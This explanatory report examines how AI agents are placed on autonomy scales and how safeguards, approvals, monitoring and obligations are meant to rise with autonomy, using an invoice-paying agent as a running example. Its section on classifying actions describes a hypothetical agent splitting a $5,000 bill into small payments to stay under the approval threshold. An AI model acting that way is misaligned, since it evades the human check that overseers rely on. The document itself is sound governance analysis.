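# Safeguards and obligations that rise with an AI agent's autonomy

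## What it means to scale safeguards with autonomy

An AI agent is software that runs on an AI model and pursues a goal over several steps by taking actions, such as sending email or making payments. A chatbot can draft a reminder about an unpaid bill, while an agent can also find the bill, send the reminder and follow up a week later. Many proposals for governing agents share the idea that safeguards should rise with autonomy: the more an agent does without a person, the more closely somebody should confine it, watch it and log its actions, and the stronger the case for requiring insurance or a licence. Here, a safeguard is any technical or organisational measure that limits, observes or stops an agent. An obligation is a duty on a named party to have a safeguard in place, report, insure or hold a licence.

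Nobody has settled exactly which systems count as agents. There is no consensus definition in IMDA's *Model AI Governance Framework for Agentic AI* (2026), the guidance that Singapore's Infocomm Media Development Authority gives to organisations deploying agents, only a set of common features: some independent planning, decision-making and action over multiple steps. Staufer, Feng and colleagues (2026), in *The 2025 AI Agent Index*, needed a firmer test, because they had to choose 30 products to survey. They required a product to work with little oversight, pursue high-level goals, change its surroundings and cope with loosely worded instructions. In practice that meant, among other things, at least three tool calls without help and write access to a computer. (A tool is software through which an agent acts, such as a browser or a payment system, and a tool call is one use of it.)

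Agents pose a separate safety problem because they can act. A chatbot usually does harm through a person, such as someone who runs malicious code it produced. An agent can hack a website directly, as Staufer and colleagues note. *Governing AI Agents* (Kolt, 2025), a law article, calls language models "copilots" and agents "autopilots". The term "agent" has no sharp boundary, but this causes only limited problems for schemes that scale safeguards by degree, because they depend on how much a system does alone rather than whether it counts as an agent.

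### Capability, action space and autonomy

People who call an agent powerful may be referring to its capability, its action space, or its autonomy. Capability is how well the agent performs, which is roughly what benchmarks measure. The action space is the set of things the agent can do, given its tools and its permissions on them. Autonomy is how far its designers intend it to act without human involvement.

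Feng, McDonald and Zhang (2025), in *Levels of Autonomy for AI Agents*, distinguish an agent's autonomy from its action space and its capability. One of their example agents can only use a calculator, but it runs continuously in the background of an application and works through large volumes of sums unsupervised, so it has a tiny action space and high autonomy. Another has many tools but stops to request the user's feedback, so it has a large action space and low autonomy. Similarly, a highly capable model that does very well on benchmarks still has low autonomy if it must consult its user before each action.

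"Levels of Autonomy for AI Agents" argues that autonomy is a design decision. A developer can raise or lower it while keeping the model, tools and environment the same. The paper's scale has five levels, from the user as operator to the user as observer. Because autonomy is partly a choice, a regulator or customer can tell a developer to change it. If it simply came with capability, limiting autonomy would amount to limiting which models may exist.

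Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026), a study of how people use its Claude models, treats autonomy as a feature of a deployment, shaped by the model's behaviour, the product's design and the user's habits. Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, requires manual approval of each action by default. But newer users switch on full automatic approval in roughly 20% of sessions, and users with 750 sessions of experience do so in more than 40%. The autonomy users grant can therefore come to differ from what the designer intended, even within the same product.

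IMDA lists "capabilities" as another name for action space, while Feng, McDonald and Zhang use "agency" for something close to it. Anyone comparing two schemes therefore has to check what each term means before comparing the levels.

### The parties

Most discussions of who puts safeguards in place rely on the parties defined in *Visibility into AI Agents* (Chan, Ezell and colleagues, 2024). The developer builds the model or other parts of the agent. The deployer operates the system and serves it to users. The user gives it instructions. The compute provider supplies and maintains the hardware, and so may be able to switch an agent off when nobody else can or will.

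One company often fills several of these roles, and the boundaries between them depend on the definitions used. If one firm trains a model and another adds the prompts, memory and tools that turn it into an agent, both can be developers under Chan and colleagues' definitions. *Practices for Governing Agentic AI Systems*, a 2023 OpenAI white paper by Shavit, Agarwal and colleagues, would call the firm that builds and operates the agent its deployer. A duty on "the developer" therefore applies to different firms depending on whose definitions the rule-writer uses.

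In their white paper, Shavit and colleagues describe a hypothetical shopping assistant whose user, outside Japan, asks it to buy supplies for a Japanese cheesecake. It buys an expensive plane ticket to Japan, and the user notices too late for a refund. The developer could have made the model more reliable, the deployer could have blocked any purchase without explicit approval, and the user could have declined to give the assistant purchasing authority. Even the airline could have required a human's consent. Each party can therefore blame the others. Shavit and colleagues argue that at least one person, company or other legal entity should be accountable for every uncompensated direct harm that an agent causes.

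### Why safeguards should rise, and why autonomy is an imperfect guide

Speed is the most obvious reason to tie safeguards to autonomy. Chan and colleagues point out that when no person has to act before an agent proceeds, it may take several consequential actions in quick succession before anyone notices. Kolt doubts that conventional ways of controlling human agents, such as monitoring and enforcement, will work on software that operates at such speed and scale.

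Harm also becomes harder to trace. Chan and colleagues imagine an agent with the standing goal of finding and hiring the best candidates for a company. It screens applications, conducts interviews, makes the hiring decisions and analyses how the new staff perform. A bias in its judgement could become entrenched in the company before anyone noticed, partly because the same agent assesses the results. Agents can also create other agents to do parts of a task. Each of these may fail in its own way, and in 2024 the researchers knew of no method for determining when an agent had created one.

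Safeguards also need to be scaled because checking takes money and attention, which makes it impractical to put the strictest safeguards on every agent. Shavit and colleagues observe that a second AI system that reads everything an agent produces can double the cost of running it. A user who must approve many actions has less time to think about each one. IMDA warns of alert fatigue and considers continuous human oversight of every agent workflow impractical at scale.

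Usage data suggest that people already oversee agents less on harder tasks. Anthropic found some human involvement in 87% of tool calls on the simplest tasks and 67% on complex ones. Both figures are upper bounds, because its classifier sometimes detected human involvement where there was none. The drop may partly reflect a different way of overseeing agents rather than neglect. Experienced Claude Code users interrupt the agent in about 9% of turns, compared with 5% for new users, which suggests that they approve fewer actions in advance and step in more often when something goes wrong.

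A single rule for all agents would waste much of this scarce attention. Kasirzadeh and Gabriel (2025) argue in *Characterizing AI Agents for Alignment and Governance* that identical standards for very different agents create "either unnecessary barriers or dangerous oversight gaps". Requiring approval for every action would make the calculator agent useless, while requiring none would be reckless for an agent that moves money. Anthropic estimates that only 0.8% of the tool calls it sampled were irreversible, so more than 99% of approvals under a universal rule would be for actions that somebody could undo. The argument doesn't depend on the exact percentage, but the estimate has limits. Anthropic sells agents and has an interest in lighter rules, and its sample covers only its own customers, with nearly half of it from software engineering. A small share of irreversible actions can still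 do most of the damage.

It is harder to show that safeguards should scale with autonomy in particular. IMDA lists five factors that affect how bad an agent's failure would be, including the reversibility of its actions and its access to sensitive data, and five that affect how likely a failure is. It counts autonomy among the likelihood factors, reasoning that a freer agent is less predictable. Kasirzadeh and Gabriel likewise place autonomy beside three other dimensions: efficacy (how much an agent can change its environment, and how much that environment matters), goal complexity and generality. They note that the same underlying model can have very different profiles depending on its tools and surroundings. A scheme based only on autonomy would place stronger safeguards on the unsupervised calculator than on the many-tool agent that asks for feedback. A sensible scheme also has to account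 for the range of actions an agent can take and what is at stake.

### OpenAI's list of practices

The OpenAI white paper, published in December 2023, is the first widely cited list of safeguards for agents. On the 14th of that month, OpenAI opened *Research into Agentic AI Systems* (2023), which offered grants of $10,000 to $100,000 for work on the same questions. Kasirzadeh and Gabriel count the white paper's definition among seven key accounts of AI agents, and Anthropic names the paper among the works that helped frame its own study.

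Shavit and colleagues avoid a sharp line between agents and other AI systems. They speak of "agenticness", which is higher the better a system can adapt as it works towards difficult goals in complicated surroundings, with little supervision, and they break it into four components:

- Goal complexity covers how hard the goal would be for a person and how wide a range of goals the system can achieve. A system that answers questions about law and programming has more of it than one that only sorts texts into those two subjects.
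- Environmental complexity covers the range of domains, parties, tools and time spans in which the system can succeed. Playing any board game expertly takes more of it than playing only chess.
- Adaptability is how well the system copes with the unexpected, as a human customer-service worker does and a rule-based phone menu does not.
- Independent execution is how far the system can reliably achieve its goals with limited human intervention. Their example is a car that drives itself under certain conditions.

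Only independent execution corresponds to autonomy as defined above, and even that depends partly on capability because of the word "reliably". The white paper does separate agenticness from performance on a given task. Still, a developer cannot set an agent's adaptability directly, as it can make the agent wait for approval. Because agenticness describes what a system can do, it is better suited to deciding how worried to be than to setting a binding limit.

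The white paper then proposes seven practices, under these names:

1. Evaluating suitability for the task
2. Constraining the action-space and requiring approval
3. Setting agents' default behaviours
4. Legibility of agent activity (letting the user see what the agent does and why)
5. Automatic monitoring
6. Attributability (making it possible to trace an agent to a responsible person)
7. Interruptibility and maintaining control

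The practices that Shavit and colleagues propose are meant as building blocks for a baseline of care. They reason that once society agrees on what a prudent developer, deployer and user should do, people can identify who fell short when an incident causes harm. They distinguish this baseline from the legal "standard of care", the conduct that a court expects of a reasonable party, but think the baseline could provide a foundation for the legal standard.

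Shavit and colleagues acknowledge in the white paper that its practices "alone are insufficient" to fully mitigate the risks of the systems of 2023, let alone catastrophic risks from more advanced ones. None of the practices covers the cybersecurity needed to stop an attacker from hijacking an agent. They list open questions after each practice, including some fundamental ones, such as how much evaluation is sufficient. They also expect that more agentic systems may need additional precautions, but they do not say which precautions should begin at what degree of agenticness.

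Two years later, outsiders still could not tell how far developers had adopted such practices. Staufer and colleagues, who surveyed products as of the end of 2025, found no public information for 135 of 240 safety-related entries, and only four of the 30 agents came with agent-specific safety evaluations. Developers may have safeguards they have not published, but a baseline meant to show who fell short is of little use to people who cannot find out what any developer did.

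### An agent that pays invoices

In a hypothetical example, a firm's agent handles 2,000 invoices a month. It reads each invoice, checks it against the firm's records and prepares the payment. It gets 1 in 200 wrong, regardless of the invoice's size. For simplicity, the full amount of each wrong payment is treated as a loss.

| | Invoices a month | Average amount | Total | Errors before review | Value of errors |
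|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Under $1,000 | 1,600 | $300 | $480,000 | 8 | $2,400 |
| Above $1,000 | 400 | $5,000 | $2,000,000 | 2 | $10,000 |
| All | 2,000 | $1,240 | $2,480,000 | 10 | $12,400 |

The firm can run this agent in three ways. In Setting A, a clerk approves every payment, making 2,000 decisions a month. In Setting B, the clerk approves only payments above $1,000, making 400 decisions a month. In Setting C, nobody approves payments. The model, its tools and its permissions are identical throughout, so capability and action space stay fixed while autonomy rises from A to C. The example also holds the error rate fixed to isolate the effect of review, although IMDA expects more autonomy to bring more error. Each setting therefore produces the same ten errors, worth $12,400, before review.

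Large invoices account for a fifth of the errors but about four-fifths of the money at risk. Setting B therefore assigns the clerk to payments according to how much money is at stake. This leaves $2,400 of errors a month that no person will see before the money goes out.

Shavit and colleagues warn that rare failures compound over a long sequence of actions. If handling an invoice took five steps, and each went wrong once in 1,000 times, about 1 invoice in 200 would come out wrong, even though each step would look excellent on its own.

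The monthly figures are also averages. If errors occur independently, about one month in seven has no large errors, and about one in twenty has five or more, worth some $25,000. A firm that tried Setting C for a month and saw no large errors would therefore have learned very little. Assuming independence is also optimistic, because a supplier's new invoice layout could cause errors on every bill from that supplier at once.

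## Placing an agent on a scale of autonomy

The firm with the invoice agent knows what its clerk does in each setting, but to apply a scheme that ties requirements to autonomy, someone must also turn those facts into a level on a published scale. Several scales are in use, and the same number can mean different things on different scales, so a level means little without the name of its scale. On the scale described next, Level 1 means that the user runs the work and calls on the agent for help. Osmani (2026), in *Agentic Autonomy Levels*, assigns Level 1 to a coding agent that edits files and runs commands itself but asks before doing anything consequential.

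### Five roles for the user

Feng, McDonald and Zhang's scale in *Levels of Autonomy for AI Agents* names each level after the role left to the user:

- **Level 1, operator.** The user plans the work and does much of it. The agent may suggest a search query or a line of code, but it does nothing until the user accepts.
- **Level 2, collaborator.** User and agent agree a plan, divide the tasks and work in parallel. The user can edit the plan and the agent's output directly, and can take over any of its tasks at any moment.
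- **Level 3, consultant.** The agent plans and carries out the work, and goes to the user for expertise and preferences. The user can pause it, comment and have steps redone, but may have no way to take over.
- **Level 4, approver.** The agent turns to the user only when it is stuck, needs something like a password, or wants sign-off on a consequential action. The user can specify beforehand which actions need approval.
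- **Level 5, observer.** The agent makes every decision and works around obstacles by itself. The user can read its activity logs and press an emergency off-switch, and has no other way to influence it.

The consultant and approver levels (Levels 3 and 4) are the hardest to tell apart in practice, because the agent asks the user questions at both. In the paper's example, an agent writing a research report might ask the user at Level 3 what the report should achieve. At Level 4, it has already chosen a format and asks the user to approve or reject it.

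The "user" on this scale can be another AI agent, so a Level 2 agent that collaborates closely with a second agent may be working with no person involved. A low level is therefore evidence of human oversight only if the user is a person.

### Singapore's four degrees and Britain's three loops

IMDA cites the five-role scale and condenses it to four degrees of human involvement, with no separate level for the consultant. Under "agent proposes, human operates", a person reviews and approves every action. Under "agent and human collaborate", the agent needs approval at significant steps, such as making a payment, and the person can take over or pause the agent at any time. Under "agent operates, human approves", the agent needs approval only for failures and critical steps, such as a payment above a set amount. Under "agent operates, human observes", nobody approves the agent's actions, though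 someone may audit them afterwards. IMDA also counts instructions as part of autonomy. An agent that must follow a detailed procedure has less autonomy than one told to use its own judgement, even if the same person approves the same steps.

The UK's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) published interim advice on agentic AI on 20 August 2026, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *NCSC Urges Stronger Controls for Agentic AI Systems*. Turner's *NCSC Publishes Interim Guidance on Agentic AI Security* reports that the advice has three categories of human oversight. With a human in the loop, people approve actions before they occur. With a human on the loop, people monitor the agent and can intervene. With a human out of the loop, the agent runs without human review.

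Even these short labels have confused readers. *NCSC has written the rules for AI that acts on its own* (Heaton, 2026), a consultancy's summary published a week later, uses "in the loop" for agents that only suggest, "on the loop" for agents that act with a person approving each step, and "out of the loop" for agents that act alone. Turner's version, which puts step-by-step approval under "in the loop", is probably right, since it agrees with an older academic scale by Simmler and Frischknecht (2021). On that scale, a human in the loop approves an action, while a human on the loop lets it proceed by not vetoing it. But a contract that says "human on the loop" should spell out what the human does.

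### The invoice agent on all three scales

In Setting A the clerk approves all 2,000 payments a month, in Setting B only the 400 above $1,000, and in Setting C none.

| Setting | *Levels of Autonomy for AI Agents* | IMDA | NCSC |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | Level 4, approver | Agent and human collaborate | In the loop |
| B | Level 4, approver | Agent operates, human approves | In the loop for large payments; on or out of the loop for small ones |
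| C | Level 5, observer | Agent operates, human observes | On the loop if somebody watches and can intervene; otherwise out |

Some of these placements are arguable. Setting A does not seem to be Level 1, even though no money moves without the clerk, because a Level 1 operator plans the work and this clerk only signs off what the agent has prepared. IMDA names a payment as the kind of step that needs approval when agent and human collaborate, which fits Setting A well. But it also expects the person to be able to take over, so a clerk who can only accept or reject would be a poor fit.

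Setting C is Level 5 only if the agent never asks for anything. If the agent writes to the clerk once a month about a missing account number, the setting drops to Level 4, even though no payment gets more scrutiny than before.

The most important disagreement between the scales is over settings A and B. The five-role scale puts them at the same level because the clerk has the same role in both, yet in B the agent makes 80% of payments, which account for 19% of the money, without approval. IMDA's degrees separate the two settings but set no limit on the "predefined amount". If the firm raised its threshold to $3 million, more than it pays out in a month, the clerk would have nothing to approve, but the agent would still nominally fall under "human approves".

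The five-role scale has no natural place for someone who approves nothing in advance but watches and can step in, though the British categories do. The agent requests nothing, as at Level 5, but the user can redirect it, as at Level 3. This arrangement isn't rare. As described earlier, experienced Claude Code users work in roughly this way, with automatic approval switched on while they stay ready to interrupt.

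### Assisted evaluation

Feng, McDonald and Zhang sketch a test called assisted evaluation, which an assessor could use instead of relying on a developer's account of how an agent behaves. The assessor chooses a set of tasks and a success threshold, such as a minimum share of tasks done correctly. In the first round the agent gets no help. If it reaches the threshold on all the main tasks, it is Level 5. If it doesn't, a standby user, who may be a person or another AI agent, gives the kind of help typical of Level 4, such as approvals and refusals. If that isn't enough, the next round adds the feedback typical of Level 3, and so on until the agent reaches the threshold. The standby user records the help given, and the assessor uses that record to assign the level.

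Testing this way takes a lot of work, since an agent that turns out to be Level 1 needs five full rounds. The assessor can skip some rounds by starting at the level they expect and then trying more or less help depending on the result. Each round also has to be large enough that an agent is unlikely to pass by luck. In a test of 100 invoices with T at 99%, an agent that gets 1 invoice in 50 wrong would pass about 40% of the time.

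The result also depends heavily on T, which the paper does not set. The invoice agent gets 99.5% of invoices right, so it passes alone and is Level 5 if T is 99%, but fails alone if T is 99.9%. At the higher threshold, it passes with a clerk reviewing every payment if the clerk catches and corrects at least eight of the ten monthly errors. If the clerk reviews only large payments, it cannot pass, because the eight errors in small payments remain and success is at most 99.6%.

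A more basic problem is that the test finds the least help an agent needs to succeed, while the paper defines autonomy by how much user involvement the designers intend. The two measures can give opposite rankings. Suppose the agent in Setting C got 1 invoice in 20 wrong. It would fail the unaided round at either threshold and rank as less autonomous than the better agent, even though nobody would be checking its payments. A firm that based its safeguards on that result would put lighter safeguards on the worse agent.

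The assessor can solve part of the problem by testing the agent with its approval gates, the points where it must wait for a person's consent, switched on. In the unaided round, the agent would then complete no payments in Setting A and about 80% of them in Setting B, so with T at 99% both would be rated Level 4, as their design implies. For Setting C, the useful finding is that the agent needs an approver but will run without one, which makes it riskier than either level suggests.

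### Reading the code

Cihon, Stein and colleagues (2025), in *Measuring AI agent autonomy*, propose assessing an agent's autonomy by reading its orchestration code, the software that routes information to and from the model, without running the agent. This is cheaper than a live test and avoids the risk of the agent doing damage during one. They tried the method on applications built with AutoGen, an open-source framework for making agents.

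They rate five attributes as lower, middle or higher autonomy. Two concern impact: the actions the system can take and the environment it runs in. The other three concern oversight: how the system arranges interactions between its agents, how often it consults a person, and what a person can see of its activity. "Autonomy" here is broader than in the five-role scale because it also includes the actions the system can take.

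Raters look for particular settings, such as AutoGen's parameter for human input, which has three values. "Always" makes an agent ask for input after every step, "terminate" lets the person decide when it stops, and "never" lets it run without waiting for anyone. Another setting determines whether the agent's code runs inside a container, which stops it from directly altering the host machine.

Three researchers rated ten applications. Eight got the highest autonomy rating for actions, and seven got it for human involvement. Overall agreement between the raters was 0.64 on Fleiss' kappa, where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is what chance would produce. They agreed most on how the agents interact (0.67) and on human involvement (0.65), and least on observability (0.47) and actions (0.30). The low agreement on actions suggests that an agent's action space is hard to determine from its code,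 although with ten applications the estimates are rough. Developers can add their own tools or combine several frameworks, so even a careful reader may not be able to tell what an agent can do.

Code can also give a misleading picture of human involvement. An AutoGen agent set to "always" ask for human input may carry on without it after a delay if its developer has supplied an automatic reply. A system may have many agents but only one that talks to a person. Cihon and colleagues could not settle whether an agent that needs approval after trying several search tools is more autonomous than one that needs it after each mouse click. They suggest the answer depends on which actions the approval covers.

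Feng, McDonald and Zhang accept code inspection as a preliminary check, but object that it doesn't capture how user and agent interact. Reading the invoice agent's code could make the agent seem more or less autonomous than it is. If the firm's banking system enforces the $1,000 limit, the agent's code will contain no approval step. If the code enforces the limit, a reader will see the approval step but won't know whether the clerk checks the invoices carefully.

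Code inspection seems better suited to surveying many agents than to determining one agent's level of autonomy. Cihon and colleagues found that developers mostly kept AutoGen's default settings for human oversight. One application, Composio, consistently overrode the default that confines code to a container. An automated tool could check thousands of open-source projects for such overrides, and a framework's maintainers could change the autonomy of many agents at once by changing a default.

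### Watching agents in use

Tests and code don't show how people use an agent. Anthropic's February 2026 study tried to find out by examining a sample of 998,481 tool calls by customers' agents built on the company's models, along with Claude Code sessions, which the company can follow from start to finish.

A Claude model rated individual tool calls by the customers' agents from 1 to 10 for risk and for autonomy. The researchers averaged the scores within groups of similar actions. A low autonomy score meant the agent seemed to be following explicit instructions, and a high score meant it seemed to be operating independently. Restaurant bookings and small code changes scored 3 to 4, while sorting customer-service requests and entering data-science competitions scored above 6. About 80% of tool calls came from agents that appeared to have at least one safeguard, and 73% appeared to have a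 person involved in some way.

Anthropic measured how long Claude Code worked before it finished, asked a question or was interrupted. The median was about 45 seconds. At the 99.9th percentile, the time rose from under 25 minutes in late September 2025 to over 45 minutes in early January 2026, then fell somewhat. The rise was smooth even when new models came out, which suggests that greater capability was not the only cause. Among Anthropic's own staff, average human interventions per session fell from 5.4 in August to 3.3 in December, while success on their hardest tasks doubled.

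Working time is a crude measure of autonomy, as the study acknowledges. A better model may finish the same job sooner, and an agent that splits its work among several helpers will too, so both would look less autonomous by this measure.

A follow-up study, Anthropic's *Agentic coding and persistent returns to expertise* (2026), instead counted decisions in about 400,000 Claude Code sessions from October 2025 to April 2026. On average, people made about 70% of the planning decisions, such as what to build and when it was finished, but only 20% of the decisions about how to carry out the plan. No single level of the five-role scale fits this pattern, because the user plans much as an operator does but the agent executes with a freedom closer to Level 3 or 4.

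The follow-up also counted how many actions the agent took per instruction. The average was about 10, but it was about 8 when the user made most of the execution decisions and about 16 when Claude made most of the planning decisions. The agent took about 5 actions per instruction for users the classifier rated as novices and about 12 for those it rated as experts. The same product can therefore run with quite different autonomy for different users.

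Observing how agents are used can also give an incomplete picture of their autonomy. Anthropic could not link its customers' tool calls into sessions or see whether a person reviewed the results elsewhere. If the invoice firm's clerk gives approvals in its accounting software, the model's developer may be unable to tell Setting A from Setting C. Usage data from a single product can also miss the most autonomous work. The follow-up covered only interactive sessions, although non-interactive use makes up a substantial share of activity. The deployer can usually measure autonomy better than the model's developer because it can see both the agent's actions and the clerk's approvals.

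### How a correct level goes out of date

An agent's classification can be correct at first and wrong a month later. Setting A depends on a clerk who reads what they approve. At 30 seconds each, 2,000 approvals take nearly 17 hours a month, so the clerk will be tempted to approve them in batches. Osmani names approval fatigue as the typical failure of agents that ask before each consequential action, and Feng, McDonald and Zhang worry about users who end up rubber-stamping. Ten errors are expected every month, so a clerk who has refused nothing for half a year has almost certainly stopped checking. Payments would then be going out as in Setting C, even though the firm's documents still described Setting A.

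Osmani describes a feature of OpenAI's coding agent Codex that sends certain final approvals to a separate reviewer agent instead of a person. The reviewer may well catch more mistakes than a tired human would. The coding agent could keep its level on the five-role scale, because an AI agent can count as the user, but in the NCSC's terms the human is no longer in the loop.

Giving an agent new tools can also invalidate its autonomy level. Feng, McDonald and Zhang propose certificates of an agent's maximum level that would lapse whenever its model, prompts, tools or environment changed, with a quicker review for small updates. Suppose the firm lets its invoice agent correct suppliers' details in the company records. Even if the rule for approving payments stays the same, the agent can now alter the evidence the clerk relies on, because it checks invoices against those records.

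An agent's level of autonomy should be provisional. Infosecurity Magazine reports that the NCSC wants organisations to reassess regularly whether an agent's autonomy is still proportionate to the risk they will accept. *The Security Autonomy Matrix* (Zeltser, 2026) gives every decision about autonomy an expiry date and a list of events that reopen it. The date matters because people may not notice some events, such as a gradual loss of attention.

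### One number or several

Even an up-to-date autonomy level may not describe an agent fully enough. A scale of autonomy alone leaves out what an agent can do, as the example of the unsupervised calculator agent showed, and how many agents there are.

Osmani argues that a single ladder was a fairly good proxy for risk in early 2026 but cannot place somebody who runs many agents at once, and therefore proposes two axes. "Agency" runs from suggesting actions to pursuing a goal independently. "Orchestration" runs from one agent on one task to a system that assigns work continuously and involves a person only when something fails. Osmani's "agency" is close in meaning to autonomy, unlike the "agency" of Feng, McDonald and Zhang.

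Fleets also make it harder for an assessor to decide which agent to classify. Suppose the invoice firm replaces its agent with one that reads invoices, one that makes payments and a supervisor that approves the payments. The payment agent is Level 4, with the supervisor as its user. If no person oversees the supervisor, the system as a whole has the autonomy of Setting C. The assessor has to follow the chain of approvals until it reaches a person, and classify the system by what that person does.

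Defenders of the five-role scale have a partial answer on the action space. Feng, McDonald and Zhang treat it as a separate lever for governing agents, and would certify a level only for a stated set of tools and a stated environment. This works for checking one agent against its own certificate, but it doesn't help a regulator decide whether a Level 4 agent with broad access needs more safeguards than a Level 5 agent with very little access. IMDA handles this better by assessing autonomy and action space separately. It describes an agent's action space by the systems the agent can reach (only a sandbox, internal systems or external ones) and by whether it can change data or only read it.

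Each added dimension multiplies the number of profiles that rules have to cover. Cihon and colleagues rate five attributes at three grades each, which allows 243 profiles, too many to write separate requirements for. A rule-maker would have to merge most of them, and so would again have to choose which differences to ignore. Two dimensions look like a workable compromise for most purposes, with the number of agents considered as well when there is more than one.

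Another response is to classify actions rather than agents. Osmani observes that a good day's engineering involves several levels of autonomy. Zeltser, who writes for security teams, sets a level for each kind of action within a workflow. An agent that clears phishing messages can safely read every mailbox, but one wrong deletion may permanently destroy a legitimate email, so reading and deleting should get different levels. Zeltser also separates autonomy from the action space, calling the latter "authority", and says that the same table could cover an agent that pays invoices.

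Yoon (2026), in *How much can you delegate to agents?*, sets an agent's level of autonomy for each task by how easy the work is to check and how easy a mistake is to undo. The four levels range from the lowest, for work that is hard on both counts, to the highest, for work that is easy on both. A payment is easy to check against an order but may be hard to recover, so it gets the second-highest level. These levels are advice about how much autonomy to allow, so they can't be used to determine how much an agent already has. Contrary to Yoon's claim, the right level also depends on the model, because an agent that makes ten times as many errors needs more checking even if each error is just as easy to find and undo.

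Classifying the invoice agent's actions separately resolves much of the earlier disagreement. Setting B was hard to place in the British categories only because it covers two kinds of payment. A payment above $1,000 has a human in the loop, and a smaller one has a human on the loop or none. The assessor can also add entries for reading invoices and for changing a supplier's bank details, and require a person to make that change.

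The weakness of this approach is that an agent can combine actions that need no approval to do something that would. An agent that splits a $5,000 bill into five payments of $1,000 stays below the threshold, so it never needs the clerk's approval. It might do this without malice, having found that small payments go through faster. The firm can set its threshold on the total paid to each supplier over a month, but somebody has to foresee each such combination. An assessor who classifies actions one by one should therefore also look at what the agent could achieve using only the actions that need no approval.

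## What published schemes require at each level

Most published schemes don't specify what each level requires. They call for safeguards that rise with autonomy or risk, then list good practices that apply to nearly every agent. The two founding papers set this pattern. Shavit and colleagues expected more agentic systems to need more precautions, and Chan and colleagues wanted closer visibility where the risk was greater, but neither group divided agents into levels.

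Later schemes are more detailed, though the most specific steps come from companies describing their own practice. Some schemes add safeguards as an agent gains autonomy, while others base the amount of autonomy they allow on the consequences of an error.

### Authors, readers and legal status

*AI Agents in Action* (2025), which the World Economic Forum wrote with the consultancy Capgemini, is for organisations that adopt agents and the providers that supply them. It has no legal force. The Forum's follow-up, *AI Agents in Action* (2026), is a playbook for authorising agents. Its main tool is a document called the Agent Capability and Authorization Profile, which the Forum's *Frontier AI Systems and Capabilities* page presents as a way to make agents' actions auditable and enforceable. The playbook aims to turn company policy into a mandate "for each deployment", so a firm would authorise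 agents one deployment at a time rather than level by level.

Singapore's framework is guidance for any organisation that deploys agents, including those it buys. IMDA published version 1.5 on 20 May 2026, after feedback from more than 60 companies, and updated it on 5 June. Much of its detail comes from case studies of named companies. These show that a company found an arrangement workable, but they are weak evidence that it prevents errors, because the companies are describing their own products and procedures.

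The Australian Signals Directorate's *Careful adoption of agentic AI services* (2026) is joint guidance for government, critical infrastructure and industry from six cyber-security agencies in Australia, Canada, New Zealand, the United Kingdom and the United States. The material is described as general and carries a disclaimer of responsibility for any loss from relying on it.

The NCSC, the British agency among the six, followed in August with a blog post giving its own interim advice, which formal guidance will eventually replace. According to *Cyber roundup*, from the accountants' professional body ICAEW, the advice is for system designers and operators in organisations of all sizes. Turner says it is mainly for organisations whose agents will have significant autonomy.

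China's guidelines date from 8 May 2026. Xinhua's *China unveils guidelines to regulate, boost innovative development of AI agents* (2026) names the internet regulator, the economic planning commission and the industry ministry as the issuing bodies. As the title suggests, the guidelines are meant to promote agents as well as control them. They are "implementation opinions", which are policy documents rather than statutes. China Policy's *standardising application and innovative development of AI agents* notes that the State Council's 2026 work plan separately called for faster progress on AI legislation. It also notes that the guidelines came just over two weeks after the authorities blocked a foreign takeover of Manus, a Chinese agent company, so national security may be part of the motive.

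### A long baseline and vague upper levels

The World Economic Forum calls its approach progressive governance. An organisation classifies its agent by function, role, predictability, autonomy, authority (the Forum's word for the action space), use case and environment. It then evaluates the agent's performance and assesses the risks. The result places the agent on a range from baseline safeguards through enhanced controls to systemic risk management.

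Only the baseline comes with a list of mechanisms. For every agent, whatever its autonomy, the Forum wants:

- access only to the data, systems and tools that the task needs
- a data protection impact assessment and other legal checks
- sandbox tests or a controlled pilot, filters on inputs and outputs, and third-party audits
- a log of every action, with anomaly alerts or dashboards
- an assigned form of human oversight, with triggers for exceptions
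- a unique identifier, and outputs tagged to the agent that produced them
- plans for monitoring, updating and eventually retiring the agent
- tools for explaining its behaviour, and measures of how far people trust it
- procedures for people to take over critical work

Above the baseline, the Forum describes only general directions. Monitoring moves from basic logging to real-time analysis by AI, and risk management from static checklists to predictive models. The scope widens from a single task to effects on the wider ecosystem. The paper sets no threshold of autonomy, authority or anything else for moving an agent up a level, so two firms could put identical agents at different levels and both be following the paper.

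The baseline is also so long that it leaves little to add. In an article about the paper, the World Economic Forum (2025) compares a robot vacuum cleaner, which has low authority and medium autonomy, to a personal assistant that can read sensitive data and act for its user. The assistant needs much more scrutiny, but taken literally, the baseline would require third-party audits and explainability tools for both. A vacuum that maps its owner's home might need a privacy assessment, but hardly the other safeguards. The Forum presumably expects the depth of each safeguard to vary, since it wants depth to scale with autonomy, authority, complexity and impact. That is sensible, but it doesn't define the minimum depth for each safeguard.

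In one of the paper's easier examples to apply, the World Economic Forum wants governance to increase when a personal assistant moves from drafting messages to sending them. Anyone can check for this change without scoring the assistant on seven dimensions. The Forum suggests safeguards such as human approval for sensitive actions and controls that reduce the assistant's permissions after an anomaly.

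The World Economic Forum's *From chatbots to personal assistants* (2026) recommends matching an agent's autonomy to the context and the risks, and adds the organisation's "institutional maturity" as a factor. An experienced team will probably notice a malfunction sooner, but a firm could also rate itself highly to justify giving an agent more autonomy.

The NCSC's advice also starts with safeguards for every deployment. According to Turner, these are good visibility of what the agent does, operational monitoring, incident procedures and a sandbox for every agent. Infosecurity Magazine reports that the NCSC recommends "robust" sandboxes for higher-risk deployments. The two accounts are compatible if every agent gets some isolation and riskier ones get more.

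The NCSC recommends additional safeguards where the consequences of failure would exceed the organisation's risk tolerance. These include classifiers (models that detect unwanted content or behaviour) and "deterministic provers" (which apply fixed logic instead of a model's judgement). For higher-risk uses, it also recommends human oversight alongside technically enforced controls, named people responsible for the agent, and real-time monitoring.

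The NCSC has a four-level scale for network restrictions, but it grades the safeguard rather than the agent. At the lowest level the agent has unrestricted network access, and at the highest it has no external access and uses a locally hosted model. A similar scale for computing runs from an agent that shares a machine with other workloads, without isolation, to one on dedicated hardware. A firm can use these scales to describe how strong its isolation is, but not to decide how much isolation an agent without human review needs. The closest Turner comes to a rule is calling a disconnected environment the most robust choice for particularly high-risk activities.

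### Companies that tie safeguards to levels

In one of IMDA's case studies, the pharmaceutical company MSD comes closer to a scheme in which a person could look up what each level requires. It divides agents into five levels of agency, based on factors such as what they may do, what data they use and how people oversee them. Agents at the lower levels go through a light review. Those in the middle need an AI impact assessment. Those at higher levels go through an enterprise architecture review, which examines how they fit into the company's IT systems, and are tested where appropriate.

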